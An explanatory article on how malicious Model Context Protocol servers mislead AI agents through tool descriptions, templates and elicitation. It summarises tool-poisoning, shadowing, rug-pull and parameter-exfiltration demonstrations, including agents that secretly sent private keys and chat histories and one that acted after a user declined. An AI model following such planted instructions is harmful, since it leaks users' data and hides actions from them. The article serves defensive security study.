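# Malicious tool descriptions and prompt templates in AI agent systems

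## Tools, prompt templates and who reads their descriptions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by using other software, for example to search a mailbox, query a database or book a flight. Developers call each of these functions a tool. The model usually has no prior knowledge of a given tool and relies on a short description from the tool's supplier, who may be a large company, a hobbyist or a fraudster. A malicious tool description is one the supplier has written to mislead the model or its user about what the tool is, who provides it or what information it needs. A dishonest supplier can also mislead them through prompt templates, which are ready-made requests that people pick from a menu and fill in.

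Most of the published work on the problem concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, data and prompt templates. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers developed it in 2024 at Anthropic, which released it as open source on 25 November of that year. Before MCP, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), every new data source needed its own custom connection. In December 2025 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation.

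Use of the protocol has grown very quickly. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that downloads of its software development kits rose from more than 90 million in November 2025 to more than 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. Downloads are a poor proxy for users because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a figure closer to the number of users, reporting that by July 2026 the directory of connectors for Claude listed over 950 servers, which millions of people used every day.

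### How a tool reaches the model

The client application is the program the user sees, such as a chat app or code editor; it runs the model and connects it to servers. A server is a program, often from a third party, that offers tools and prompt templates. (The Model Context Protocol's own documents call the application the "host" and use "client" for the component inside it that maintains the link to one server.) The protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of the editor Visual Studio Code, which can connect both to a server on the user's own machine that gives access to local files and to a server that the company Sentry runs on its own platform. Someone who connects to a remote server like Sentry's normally has no copy of its code to inspect.

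Once connected, the application requests a list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, a schema, and usually a display title. The schema is a machine-readable definition of the tool's arguments (the fields to fill in) and the type of value each accepts. Each argument can also have its own description. For example, a harmless weather tool in the same overview has the description "Get current weather information for any location worldwide". Its two arguments are a location, which can be a city name, an address or coordinates, and a choice of temperature units.

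The application then gathers the tools from all connected servers into a single registry and adds their definitions to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. Suppose the user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model generates a structured request with the name of the weather tool, the location and the units. The application forwards this request to the server, which returns a line about temperature and cloud. The application adds that line to the context so the model can answer.

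The user may never have read a tool's description. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers class tools as "model-controlled", meaning that a model can find and call them by itself. The specification's page on tools recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, that applications make clear which tools the model can use, and that they show the user what a call contains before sending it. Developers don't have to follow these recommendations and can build whatever interface they like.

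The same page warns that a tool's name need only be unique within its own server, so two servers may each offer a tool called "search". Two servers may even report the same name for themselves. The maintainers advise applications to add their own identifier to tell such tools apart. Impersonation, which means presenting a server, tool or template as one that the user or model already trusts, can therefore begin with just the choice of a name.

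Applications with many connections have begun to load a tool's full definition only when the model needs it. The model first searches a catalogue, by keyword or by similarity of meaning, to find the tool. In a comparison in the Model Context Protocol guide for client developers, loading every definition at the start takes up about 150,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), while loading them on demand takes about 2,000. Fewer unneeded descriptions reach the model as a result, but the search runs over names and descriptions, so the supplier's wording now also affects whether the model finds the tool.

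### A prompt template from menu to model

A prompt template takes a different path. The code-review example on the *Prompts* page of the Model Context Protocol specification is simple enough to follow from end to end.

1. **Listing.** The application requests the server's templates. The server returns one with the title "Request Code Review", a description according to which it asks the model to analyse code quality and suggest improvements, and a single required argument with the description "The code to review".
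2. **Selection.** The application shows the template to the user, typically as a slash command, an entry that appears when the user types "/" in the chat box. The user picks it.
3. **Filling in.** The user supplies the code, in this case a two-line Python function that prints a greeting. The application sends the name of the template and the code to the server.
4. **Delivery.** The server returns a finished message: a request to review this Python code, followed by the function. The application adds the message to the conversation and the model responds to it.

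What the user types into a prompt template goes to the server before the model processes any of it. This is unremarkable for a code review, and if the server runs on the user's own computer, the code may never leave the machine. But if the server is remote, its operator, honest or not, receives the text whatever the model does afterwards.

The finished message in the example is also labeled with the role "user", as a person's own words would be, although the server wrote the sentence around the code. The format also permits messages with the role "assistant", which appear in the conversation as the model's own earlier replies. A message may contain text, images or whole documents. The format does not ensure that the finished message matches the description the user saw in the menu. An honest developer makes them match, but the application cannot check this automatically.

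A user's control over a prompt template is limited to deciding whether to run it, and the user bases that decision on a title and description that the server wrote. A table in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) sorts a server's offerings by who controls them: tools are model-controlled, resources (files and other data) are application-controlled, and prompt templates are "user-controlled". The last term could easily be read as meaning that the user determines what the template contains. The current page on templates explains that the server defines the content and that the term concerns "who decides when the prompt is used, not who authors its content". The corresponding passage in the November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) uses the term without this explanation.

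An application can narrow the gap by showing the full text. The Model Context Protocol guide to servers lists "Transparent display of the prompt's underlying template" among its design principles but does not require it, and the specification leaves the interface to each developer. The security section of the page on templates is a single sentence, much less detailed than the one for tools. It requires implementers to validate inputs and outputs carefully to prevent injection attacks and unauthorised access.

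### Two readers

The server writes all of the text discussed so far. The readers differ, and so do the decisions that rest on each piece.

| Text from the server | Main reader | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name and description | Model | Whether and when to call the tool |
| Argument description in a tool | Model | What to put in the field |
| Template title and description | Person | Whether to run the template |
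| Argument description in a template | Person | What to type |
| Finished template message | Model | How to carry out the request |

Models usually read tool descriptions and people usually read template descriptions, though some applications let users open a tool's description, and a developer could pass a template's description to the model. A false tool description can therefore mislead a model, often without any person having seen it. If a template contains a false argument description, it misleads the user, much as a misleading label on a web form does. Even a model that resists every manipulation would not help, because the user has already typed the information and the application has already sent it.

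People also have less to go on than models when they fill in a field. The schema of a tool can restrict an argument to a number or to a fixed list of options. Arguments in a template have no types: every value travels as plain text, and the guide to servers therefore directs developers to use the description to specify the expected format. For the person at the keyboard, the supplier's one-line explanation may be the only indication of what belongs in the box. (Servers can also request information in the middle of a task, through a feature called elicitation, and the protocol has separate rules on sensitive data for that case.)

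If a tool has one text for the model and another for the user, the two can come to differ. Microsoft guidance from June 2026 describes a scenario in which a developer changes a tool's description but not its name or the summary shown to the user. If the application does not ask for approval again, the new description takes effect without anyone reviewing it. The security literature calls this kind of change after approval a "rug pull". The protocol allows tool lists to change so that suppliers can add functions and correct mistakes. A server can notify applications when its list changes, but only applications that have subscribed receive these notices.

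A template that the user picks can also influence which tools the model calls. In the guide to servers, a user planning a holiday picks a "Plan a vacation" template from a travel server. The application has made the tools of three servers available to the model, so the template can lead the model to call a tool on a separate weather server, and the same task goes on to use the user's calendar and email. This is an advertised benefit of the protocol, but it also means that a template or tool description can influence how the model uses everything else the user has connected, subject to whatever approvals the application requires.

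### Why documentation can act as an instruction

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. The classic case is a hidden command in a web page or email that an agent reads. Tool poisoning, which security researchers demonstrated publicly in 2025, is prompt injection placed in a tool's description or other metadata. A command in an email has no effect until the agent opens the email, whereas a tool description may be in the context from the start of the conversation. The poisoned description can influence how the model uses other tools even if the model never calls the poisoned one.

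The weakness comes from how applications assemble a model's input. *Explaining prompt* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a production system joins the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, tool definitions and the user's request into one sequence and passes it to the model in a single call. Developers label the parts and train models to give some more authority than others, but the labels are themselves part of the input, and a model's tendency to follow them is learned. In database programming, a programmer can send a command and a customer's data separately, and the database will then not run the data as a command, whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent, so training can make harmful responses to tool descriptions rarer but cannot rule them out.

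Perfectly separating instructions from data would still leave a problem specific to tools, because an honest tool description is supposed to change what the model does, by explaining when to use the tool and how to write the arguments. The specification's page on tools advises developers whose servers store something between calls, such as a shopping basket, to put the expiry rule in the description so that the model can take it into account. A model that ignored all guidance from tool descriptions would be safe from poisoned ones but would use ordinary tools badly. The model therefore has to judge whether each piece of guidance falls within the tool's proper business. A weather service has good reason to ask for a city but not for a bank statement. Many requests are less clear-cut, and a supplier can always offer a plausible reason for them.

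Whether to believe a reason given in a tool description depends on who supplied it, which the wording cannot establish. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore directs developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It does not specify how an application should decide which servers to trust, and the maintainers acknowledge that the protocol cannot enforce their security principles. This leaves both tasks to each application's developers, and to users when they are asked for approval.

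### Plugins, skills and other tool systems

The same is true outside MCP. Developers who connect a model to functions directly through a model provider's API also supply a name, a description and a list of arguments for each function, and the model uses these to choose which function to call. Plugins package tools and guidance so that users can install them together. Agent skills are written instructions for a kind of task, which an application loads when that kind of task comes up.

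Skills can also arrive through an MCP server. Soria Parra and Delimarsky date the beta version of this feature to October 2026, and Anthropic announced a public beta in Claude on 24 November. According to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), servers can publish skills alongside their tools, containing best practices, step-by-step workflows or playbooks for a particular customer. Claude loads a skill only when it needs one. The skills update with the server, so users have nothing separate to install. This is convenient, but it also lets a supplier revise the guidance without any action by the user. A skill consists entirely of instructions to the model, so a filter that looked for commands hidden in documentation would flag every legitimate skill along with the malicious ones.

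## What the protocol says about servers that ask for information

A server can get information about its user in three ways. It can offer a prompt template with a field for the user to fill in, or a tool with an argument that the model fills in from its context. It can also use elicitation, which means asking the user during a task, through a form or a web address. A developer can ask the same question in any of these ways, but the protocol has detailed rules only for elicitation.

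Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the current version of the specification on 28 July 2026. Some of its rules apply to servers and others to client applications. "MUST" marks a requirement, and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that developers may set aside if they have a good reason. According to the Model Context Protocol overview, the words have these meanings only when capitalized in full.

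### The rules for elicitation

In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), a server needs the user's GitHub username. When the application calls one of the server's tools, the server returns a request for more input instead of a result. The request contains a message to the user ("Please provide your GitHub username") and a definition of a form for the answer. The application displays the form, the user fills it in, and the application repeats the call with the answer attached. Form fields can accept text, numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list. The server can also supply default answers, which the application should fill in beforehand.

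Answers to a form pass through the application on their way to the server. In "URL mode", the server provides a web address, the application only opens that page in the browser, and whatever the user types there goes straight to the page's operator. The Model Context Protocol page on elicitation forbids servers to use a form to request "passwords, API keys, access tokens, or payment credentials" and requires them to use a web address instead. API keys and access tokens are strings of characters that let a program into an account.

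Client applications have duties of their own. An application that supports elicitation must:

- make clear which server is asking
- give the user clear ways to decline and to cancel
- for a form, let the user review and change the answers before sending them
- for a web address, show the full address and its domain, and open it only after the user explicitly agrees
- open the page in a way that prevents the application and the model from reading what the user types.

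The protocol also recommends, but does not require, that applications make clear what information the server is requesting and why. It makes the same kind of recommendation for highlighting the domain, so that a familiar name at the start of a long address does not mislead anyone, and for warning about addresses with ambiguous characters.

The browser route is meant to keep credentials away from the application. Barbettini and Dawson (2025), in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions*, argue that passwords and keys must never pass through intermediary systems, and that servers without a safe route would ask for them in forms. The browser route does not protect the user from the server, whose operator receives any API key the user types into the server's own page. Connecting an account at another company can be safer, because the user logs in on that company's page and the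 server receives a token for the access the user approved, without seeing the password.

A drawback of the browser route is that the application cannot read the page, so it cannot detect when a page that supposedly confirms a payment also asks for something else. The user has to judge the page by its address and content, as on any other website.

The specification's passage on phishing covers attacks by one user of an honest server on another. The attacker starts a request that produces a login link, then persuades the victim to open it. The victim logs in, believing that this connects their own account, and the server attaches the resulting access to the attacker's account. To prevent this, a server must verify that whoever opens the link is the person for whom it made the request. The passage does not cover phishing by the server's own operator, against which the user can rely only on the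 address on the screen and the option to decline.

The July 2026 version also changed when a server may ask for information. Servers could previously send an elicitation request on their own initiative. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, they must now include it in a reply to a request from the application. The security company Akamai says the new version ends unsolicited prompts from servers. A server can still ask repeatedly, because when the application repeats its call, the server may reply with another request for input. The June and November 2025 versions recommended that applications limit how often servers can ask, but the current page does not.

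Akamai also warns that the protocol's newer interactive interfaces could enable phishing through AI applications that people trust. An optional extension called MCP Apps lets servers display forms and other interactive elements inside the conversation. The protocol's page on elicitation has no rules for information that users enter through these elements.

An elicitation request also may not reach a person. According to the documentation for the official Model Context Protocol Python SDK, a client that is itself an agent may either ask the user or generate a response automatically. If it generates the response, a model decides what to disclose, much as it does when it fills in a tool argument.

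### From "sensitive information" to secrets

The Model Context Protocol introduced elicitation in June 2025 with a broader ban than it has now. That month's version of *Elicitation* says "Servers MUST NOT use elicitation to request sensitive information", but doesn't define "sensitive". It also required less of client applications than the current version does. It only recommended that they show which server was asking, let users change their answers and offer a way to refuse.

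Barbettini and Dawson submitted their proposal in July 2025, and the specification of November 2025 included it. The ban now covered only forms, because servers had another way to request credentials, and the main recommendations to applications became requirements. A Model Context Protocol draft with the new rules gives credentials as an example of sensitive information but still does not define the term. The maintainers later added a definition, which appears in both the November 2025 specification and the current one. Sensitive information "refers to secrets and credentials that grant access or authorize transactions". Names, email addresses and usernames are not "categorically prohibited". Servers may ask for them, and users can review the request and decline.

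The definition resolved an ambiguity in the June 2025 page, which prohibited requests for sensitive information but also gave developers a model form that asked for the user's full name, email address and age. The ban was evidently not meant to cover all personal data, but developers could not tell what it did cover. A ban on requests for passwords and payment credentials is much easier to follow, and software could check forms for such requests.

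However, the definition leaves out much that people consider private. A diagnosis, a religious belief or an immigration status does not grant access to anything, so a form may ask for it. These don't really fit under "general contact or profile information" either, and the page has no separate rule for them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation puts data about health and religious belief in a special category with stricter conditions, so a developer who follows the protocol exactly may still break the law.

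The Agent Client Protocol, a related standard that connects code editors to AI agents, defines secrets in nearly the same way as MCP. It also states explicitly that if the application cannot open web addresses, the agent must not use a form to request secrets. The agent must find another safe method or let the operation fail. In MCP, this follows only from combining the rule that servers must use a web address to request secrets with the rule that they must not use a mode the application does not support. Developers could easily overlook this, especially because an application that declares support for elicitation without naming a mode counts as supporting only forms.

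### What covers templates and tools

The Model Context Protocol page on prompt templates has a one-sentence security section, which does not restrict what a template's fields may ask the user for. The page does not ban requests for passwords, and it does not require applications to show which server wrote the template or to let users check their answers before sending them.

When a user picks a prompt template, the server may reply with an elicitation request before delivering the finished message. The protocol explicitly forbids the server from asking for a password in that request, but no specific rule stops it from asking for one in the template's own fields, which the user fills in earlier.

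The protections for tools are mainly recommendations to applications. The Model Context Protocol page on tools recommends that applications show users a call's contents before sending it, to prevent deliberate or accidental data leaks, and ask them to confirm sensitive operations. The page mentions sensitive arguments only in a technical note about copying an argument's value into the header of a web request. Systems between the application and the server can read that header, so the note advises developers not to do this with passwords, API keys, tokens or personally identifiable information. This advice implies that tools may have such arguments. It also treats ordinary personal data as sensitive, which the page on elicitation does not.

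The broad principles in the overview apply to all three routes. Under them, users must consent to and understand all access to their data, and applications must obtain explicit consent before exposing user data to a server or calling any tool. Most of this wording dates from the November 2024 version of the Model Context Protocol specification. But every "must" is in lower case, so by the overview's own convention none is a formal requirement. The part that uses capitalized keywords recommends that developers build "robust consent and authorization flows". The page on tools also recommends human approval of calls but does not require it, although the overview's wording would make it compulsory.

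The principles are hard to apply to templates. Someone who types an answer into a field and presses Enter has in a sense consented to sending it. But their understanding of what they agreed to depends on the server's description of the field, and no rule requires the application to add to that description.

### A pharmacy reminder by each route

Suppose an honest server reminds people to take their medicines. It could add advice about meals and timing if it had information on what condition each medicine treats.

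Suppose a user picks a template called "Set up a reminder" and types "type 2 diabetes" into an argument field for their medical condition. The application sends this to the server. The specification doesn't prohibit the question, and the general principles call only for consent, which the user has arguably given. The user is best placed to notice an excessive request. The application also has the field's description and could display a warning, but its developer has no duty to build one.

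A server can receive personal information through a tool argument. For example, a user writes, "Remind me to take metformin at eight," and the server's tool has an optional argument for the condition. The model may fill it in because the user mentioned diabetes earlier in the conversation, or because metformin is a common diabetes drug. The user has then disclosed a diagnosis without being asked for it. The application should show the inputs before the call so that the user can object. If it does not, the only remaining safeguard is that the model might leave the field empty.

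With elicitation, the server asks for the user's medical condition in a form. The application must show which server is asking and let the user change the answer or refuse. The form is allowed today because a medical condition is not a credential. In June 2025 it would arguably have been a breach, since most people would call a diagnosis sensitive information. The server could also ask on a web page, but then the application would show the page's address without being able to see the question.

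The differences matter more if the server asks for the password to the user's pharmacy account. Asking for it in an elicitation form clearly breaches the specification. The application receives the form's text and could recognise the request, but the specification does not require it to check or block anything. The specification does not explicitly prohibit the same request in a template field or a tool argument.

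| Route | Who supplies the answer | Main rule | Who could notice an improper request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template argument | User | None on what the field may ask for | User; application, if its developer adds a check |
| Tool argument | Model | Application should show inputs before the call | User, if the application shows them; model |
| Elicitation by form | User, or an agent acting for the user | No secrets; application must identify the server and allow refusal | User; application, if its developer adds a check |
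| Elicitation by web address | User | Application must show the full address and obtain consent | User |

People who review servers for a company or a public directory could also notice what a server asks for. They can read the fields of templates and tools in the lists the server returns, but they also have to test the server, because an elicitation request appears only when the feature that triggers it runs.

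### Whose name is on the request

Applications must show which server is asking for information, but this helps only if the user can tell servers apart. A server's self-reported name is not enough, because another server may use the same one. The page on elicitation does not specify how an application should identify the server, so an application might meet the requirement by displaying the self-reported name, even when an imitation of the pharmacy server is using the real one's name. A web address is better evidence because two operators cannot hold the same domain, although an impostor can register a similar one.

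Tool annotations have the same weakness. These are optional labels that a server uses to declare, for example, that a tool only reads data or that it may delete something. An application can use them to decide when to ask for approval. The overview's general advice is to distrust descriptions unless they come from a trusted server, and the page on tools makes this a formal requirement for annotations.

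The maintainers disagreed over whether such labels were worth having. In a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, they recall that Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how an application could use a flag it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that applications should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's title. The compromise was to call every annotation a "hint" and let each application decide how much weight to give it.

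The post makes an exception for the title, which it describes as useful even from an untrusted server because the worst outcome is "a bad display name". That is reasonable for judging whether a tool might delete files, but impersonation works by showing a false display name, so Hosmer's stricter position fits that case better.

Even truthful annotations would not help the pharmacy's users much, because the four behavioural hints don't cover what personal data a tool collects. They cover only whether the tool changes anything, whether the change is destructive, whether repeating the call is safe and whether the tool reaches outside systems. If an application skips confirmation for tools marked as read-only, the user loses a chance to notice a diagnosis among the inputs. GitHub and OpenAI have proposed annotations for trust and sensitivity, which were still a draft in March 2026. For guarantees,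 the maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment, because a dishonest server can mislabel its tools.

### Rules that bind only honest servers

The ban on requesting passwords guides honest developers and gives applications and directories a clear reason to reject a server that breaks it, but a fraudster will ignore it. The application has to protect users from dishonest servers by identifying the server accurately, showing the address and making it easy to refuse. Applications differ in what they display. According to the March 2026 post, most treat installing a server as sufficient evidence of trust and draw no further distinctions.

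A server that runs on the user's own computer may have direct access to files there, so it may not need to ask for the information in them. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends warning users that such servers run with the same privileges as the application. An application that offers one-click installation must show the exact command and obtain explicit approval before running it. The decision to install such a server can therefore matter more than any later decision about a particular piece of data.

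A legitimate server can also pass on an attacker's request. *MCP Phantom Task Injection* (2026), by Elliot Belt, the alias of security tester Felix Billières, describes how an outsider who had obtained a user's session identifier could cause a legitimate server to ask that user for credentials. The application would correctly identify the request as coming from a server the user had chosen to trust. Belt demonstrated the attack with a purpose-built server and a client that approved requests automatically. This shows that the attack works on a server with the flaws it requires, but not how many real servers have those flaws or how often people would comply.

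Belt reported the problem to Anthropic, which closed the report as "Informative". According to Belt, Anthropic replied that the attack needs a server that already violates the specification, for example by requesting credentials in a form or failing to tie a session to a verified user. Belt considers this fair and agrees that a fully compliant server would block every step. Anthropic also passed the finding to the protocol's maintainers and acknowledged that the authentication requirements should be clearer. Belt still objects that the relevant rules are scattered across the specification, so developers may not realise that the rules work together as a defence.

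The July 2026 version removed sessions from the protocol and moved the feature for long-running tasks, which the demonstration also relied on, into an optional extension. Servers that still use an earlier version need the older guidance on protecting session identifiers. Under the new version, a server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, issues its own identifier for it. The security guidance warns that attackers could steal or guess these identifiers too, and forbids servers to accept possession of one as proof of who the user is.

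## Published demonstrations of false and imitated descriptions

Between 1 April and 15 May 2025, three security companies published demonstrations in which text from a malicious server changed what an AI agent did with its user's data. Each company wrote its own server. *MCPXKIT* (2025), a toolkit for analysing the protocol's security, credits the first company with proposing the tool poisoning attack.

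### A calculator that collected credentials

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), by Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, describes two tests in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. For the first, they wrote a tool that adds two numbers and has an extra text field. In the tool's description, they told the model to read certain files on the user's computer and put the contents in that field. One file held settings that typically include credentials for other servers, and another held a private key for logging in to remote machines. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read the files and sent their contents with the numbers.

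Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation box showed little more than the tool's name, and even its expanded view left out the key. The description also included an instruction for the model not to mention the files, so the conversation looked like ordinary arithmetic.

In the second test, the user had connected both a trusted email server and the malicious calculator. According to the calculator's description, the email tool had to send every message to a particular address for technical reasons. The agent complied even when the user had named a different recipient, and the calculator never had to run. The changed recipient appeared only in the arguments of the email tool call.

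A week later, Invariant Labs combined this technique with a tool description that changed after the user had approved it. In *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the malicious server first offered an accurately described tool that returned a fact of the day. The second time the server started, it supplied a new description that told the model to redirect messages sent through a trusted WhatsApp server and attach the user's chat history. Cursor requested approval for the outgoing message but not for the new description. The approval dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a one-word greeting. The chat history was further along the same line, and the user had to scroll sideways to see it.

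Invariant Labs also tried an attack without a malicious server, sending the user a WhatsApp message that contained an instruction. This exposed the user's contacts, but the researchers had to adapt the text and found the attack slightly harder. They suggest that models may give tool descriptions more authority than tool results.

### Effects before the first call

The security firm Trail of Bits calls the same weakness "line jumping", because a description reaches the model before any check on tool calls applies. The firm's *Jumping the line*, published on 21 April 2025, describes a tool that supposedly reports on the user's computer. According to its description, the computer runs an unusual operating system that requires a certain prefix on every command. No such system exists, and the prefix opens the user's home folder to every account on the machine. The applications and models the firm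 tested, including Claude Desktop, added the prefix when they used other tools.

Here the model received a false fact rather than a strange request like the one in the calculator's description. Adding the prefix would have been correct if the operating system had existed. A user who saw the command could have refused it, but Trail of Bits points out that several code editors let people turn off approval for commands, and that people often use an assistant for tasks they don't know well enough to check.

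Two days later, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) presented a supposed spelling and compliance checker. Its description instructed the model to send the tool the entire conversation as soon as a common phrase appeared. Until then the tool would do nothing unusual, so a brief trial could easily miss the problem. The post does not name the application or the model, or describe what the user saw. It notes that some servers prompt users to type credentials into the chat, where this kind of attack would collect them.

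### A field name without an instruction

Anyone who read the full descriptions in these demonstrations would have found the instructions. In *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters* (2025), Pearcy, a researcher at the security company HiddenLayer, showed that an attacker may not need such instructions. Pearcy built another adding tool and described it only as adding two numbers. The tool also had fields that it did not need for the sum, and their names indicated what kind of data belonged there.

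Claude Desktop, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, filled these fields with the conversation so far, the inputs and outputs of other servers' tools, and the system prompt (the standing instructions that the application gives the model). The model's responses varied. Pearcy compared the system prompt with versions already public and found only small differences, which suggests that the model had copied it rather than invented it. A user who examined the contents of the call could see the data.

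Pearcy also tried a description that told the model what to do if the user declined the call. When the user declined, the model used another server's tool to create a file without asking for consent again.

### Borrowed signals of trust

A false description works better if it resembles something the model or the user already has reason to trust. The descriptions in the published attacks imitate several such things.

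**Identical or similar names.** An attacker can register a tool or server under the same name as a well-known one, or a name that differs by one character. In *MCPSecBench* (2025), Yang and colleagues gave a malicious tool almost the same name as a harmless utility and tested it in three client applications. All three consistently used the malicious tool. The researchers conclude that selection depends on matching words, not on who supplied the tool. A similar server name can also mislead a person choosing from a directory. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol, gives the example of two names that differ only in punctuation.

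Nothing in the protocol ties a description to its author, so an impostor can copy a real tool's description word for word. The model and the user then read an accurate description of the real tool, but the impostor's server may do something else. Reading the text more carefully would not expose the impostor, since the only false part is who is offering it. *MCPSecBench* includes a related test in which the researchers tailored a malicious tool's description closely to the user's request, and again all three applications preferred that tool. This tests persuasive wording, however, and does not isolate the effect of copying.

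**Claimed authority.** Both Trail of Bits descriptions said the tool was necessary for auditing and compliance. Such a claim makes a request look like a legal or company requirement, and the model usually cannot check it. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested such claims on five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models. Each model had to prepare a product offer for an invented customer, whose age, gender, income bracket and occupation were in the model's context. A memo in the task said the offer required these details, for instance for an audit.

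In 90 of the 120 runs, the prompt also contained an explicit policy against sending the details, but the models included them in 40 of those 90. Under the strictest policy, the two DeepSeek configurations disclosed nothing, while the three Claude configurations disclosed protected details in 8 of 18 runs. The experiment is only indirect evidence about tool suppliers because the false claim was in a document, not a tool description. Dong and colleagues recorded the calls without sending them anywhere.

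**Text in one tool about another.** The redirected emails are an example of shadowing. The model follows malicious text in one tool, but the user sees a call to a different tool with a good reputation. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) distinguishes between extra instructions in a tool that the user's task naturally calls and those in a background tool that the user never invokes. Shen and colleagues instead use "shadowing" for conflicts between tool names, so figures for shadowing from different studies may not measure the same attack.

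**Change after approval.** This attack relies on an earlier approval by the user or an employer. The user believes the approval still covers the tool, and the model gets no sign that the description has changed. In a scenario from Microsoft's June 2026 guidance, a finance department uses an outside server to check suppliers' bank details. The altered description includes an instruction, presented as a fraud check, to attach a summary of 30 unpaid invoices to each request. An analyst asks a routine question and gets a normal answer, while the summary goes to the attacker. Every step uses access that the company had already granted. Microsoft presents this as an illustration and reports no measurements.

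A false signal can also pass through the model to the user. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that appeared to check a bank balance. Its description contained an instruction for the model to show the user a harmlessly worded link to an attacker's site. If the model complies, the user receives the link from an assistant they trust and may never learn that the server's supplier wrote it.

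### Fields that ask for more than the task needs

Pearcy's test used fields designed to extract data, but models also disclose too much to tools that are not malicious. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist's office. The model sends the weather service the full name and address of a cancer centre, although the name of the city would be enough. This gives the service a strong hint about the user's health that it did not request.

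Li and Xu gave 20 everyday requests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Between 81% and 88% of the resulting tool calls contained sensitive information that the tool did not need. Explicit instructions to protect privacy reduced the share to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama. Most of this unneeded information went into free-text fields such as search queries, descriptions and notes.

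These are old models, but more recent ones behave similarly. In *ArguShield*, Fu and Fu (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.7-Code and Qwen3.7-Plus on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. The models sent roughly four in five of the values that the researchers had labelled as ones to withhold or check with the user first. Fu and Fu also took tool definitions from 26 public MCP servers, including those of Shopify and GitHub, and built a privacy-sensitive task around each. Without protection, the agent disclosed something it should not have in 24 of the 26.

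Loosely defined free-text fields, such as those for notes or context, are common. Fu and Fu cite Shayesteh and Wilson, who found at least one in 36.9% of 2,344 specifications for connecting OpenAI's custom GPTs to outside services. Developers can include such fields for innocent reasons, since they let a tool handle requests the developers did not foresee.

A dishonest supplier can take advantage of this without writing anything that looks like an attack. *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather tool whose description adds that relevant information about the user will make the forecast more accurate. The sentence contains no command to read a file or hide anything, and an honest developer might write something like it. A reviewer would have to judge whether the tool needs the information, which is harder than spotting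 a suspicious instruction.

It is not clear how much the wording of a field's description matters. Li and Xu, and Fu and Fu, measured what models put into the fields they were given, but neither study compared a narrow and a broad description of the same field. Some of the excess information may come from the models' general tendency to pass on whatever might help.

A person filling in a prompt template could make the same mistake. If the pharmacy template had a field for "anything else we should know", a user might well mention other illnesses, because real pharmacies ask about them. Unlike a model, the user knows what they have typed and may remember that some of it is private, but they have little reason to question a field that looks routine. None of the 2025 disclosures tested this.

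### What the threat taxonomies add

Early lists of threats to MCP included many with little evidence behind them. *MCPXKIT* says that most scenarios in a 2025 taxonomy by Hou and colleagues, which includes name collision, were still theoretical. Shen and colleagues were stricter and kept a threat only if they found documented evidence that someone had carried it out, in a laboratory or in the real world. They drew on vulnerability databases, security advisories, published demonstrations and observations of server registries.

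Support for the entries is uneven. For misleading approval dialogs, Shen and colleagues list only one primary source, which is another catalogue, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from the security organisation OWASP. The entry for tools that request more access than they need draws partly on a benchmark. Inclusion in the taxonomy therefore does not show that anyone has tested the effect on people.

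Prompt templates receive much less attention than tools. None of the 38 entries in Shen and colleagues' catalogue covers a template field that gets a person to type in private data. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) includes prompts from servers among the texts that can influence an agent before any tool runs, but it focuses on their effect on the model, not on the person filling in the field.

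The table separates what the works above have demonstrated from what they only describe.

| Form | Signal it borrows | Whom it misleads | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or similar name | Reputation of the real tool or server | Model choosing a tool; person choosing a server | Demonstrated for models; described for people |
| Copied description | Accurate text of the real tool | Both | Described; no separate test |
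| Claimed authority | Law, audit or company rules | Model; person reading an approval request | Demonstrated for models; described for people |
| Text about another tool | Reputation of the other tool | Both | Demonstrated for models; the dialog hid the change from view |
| Change after approval | Earlier approval | Both | Demonstrated in Cursor |
| Broad tool argument | Appearance of a normal field | Model | Demonstrated |
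| Broad template argument | Appearance of a normal form | Person | Not demonstrated; no entry in *MCP-38* |

For entries marked "both" in the table, the evidence about people is limited to what appeared on screen. The researchers ran these tests themselves and knew what to look for, so the tests do not measure how many ordinary users would have noticed.

### From one configuration to others

A successful demonstration proves that an attack is possible with a particular application, model, set of tools and text. However often the attacks work, the published demonstrations refuted the assumptions that a tool is harmless until someone calls it and that a confirmation box lets users see what they are approving.

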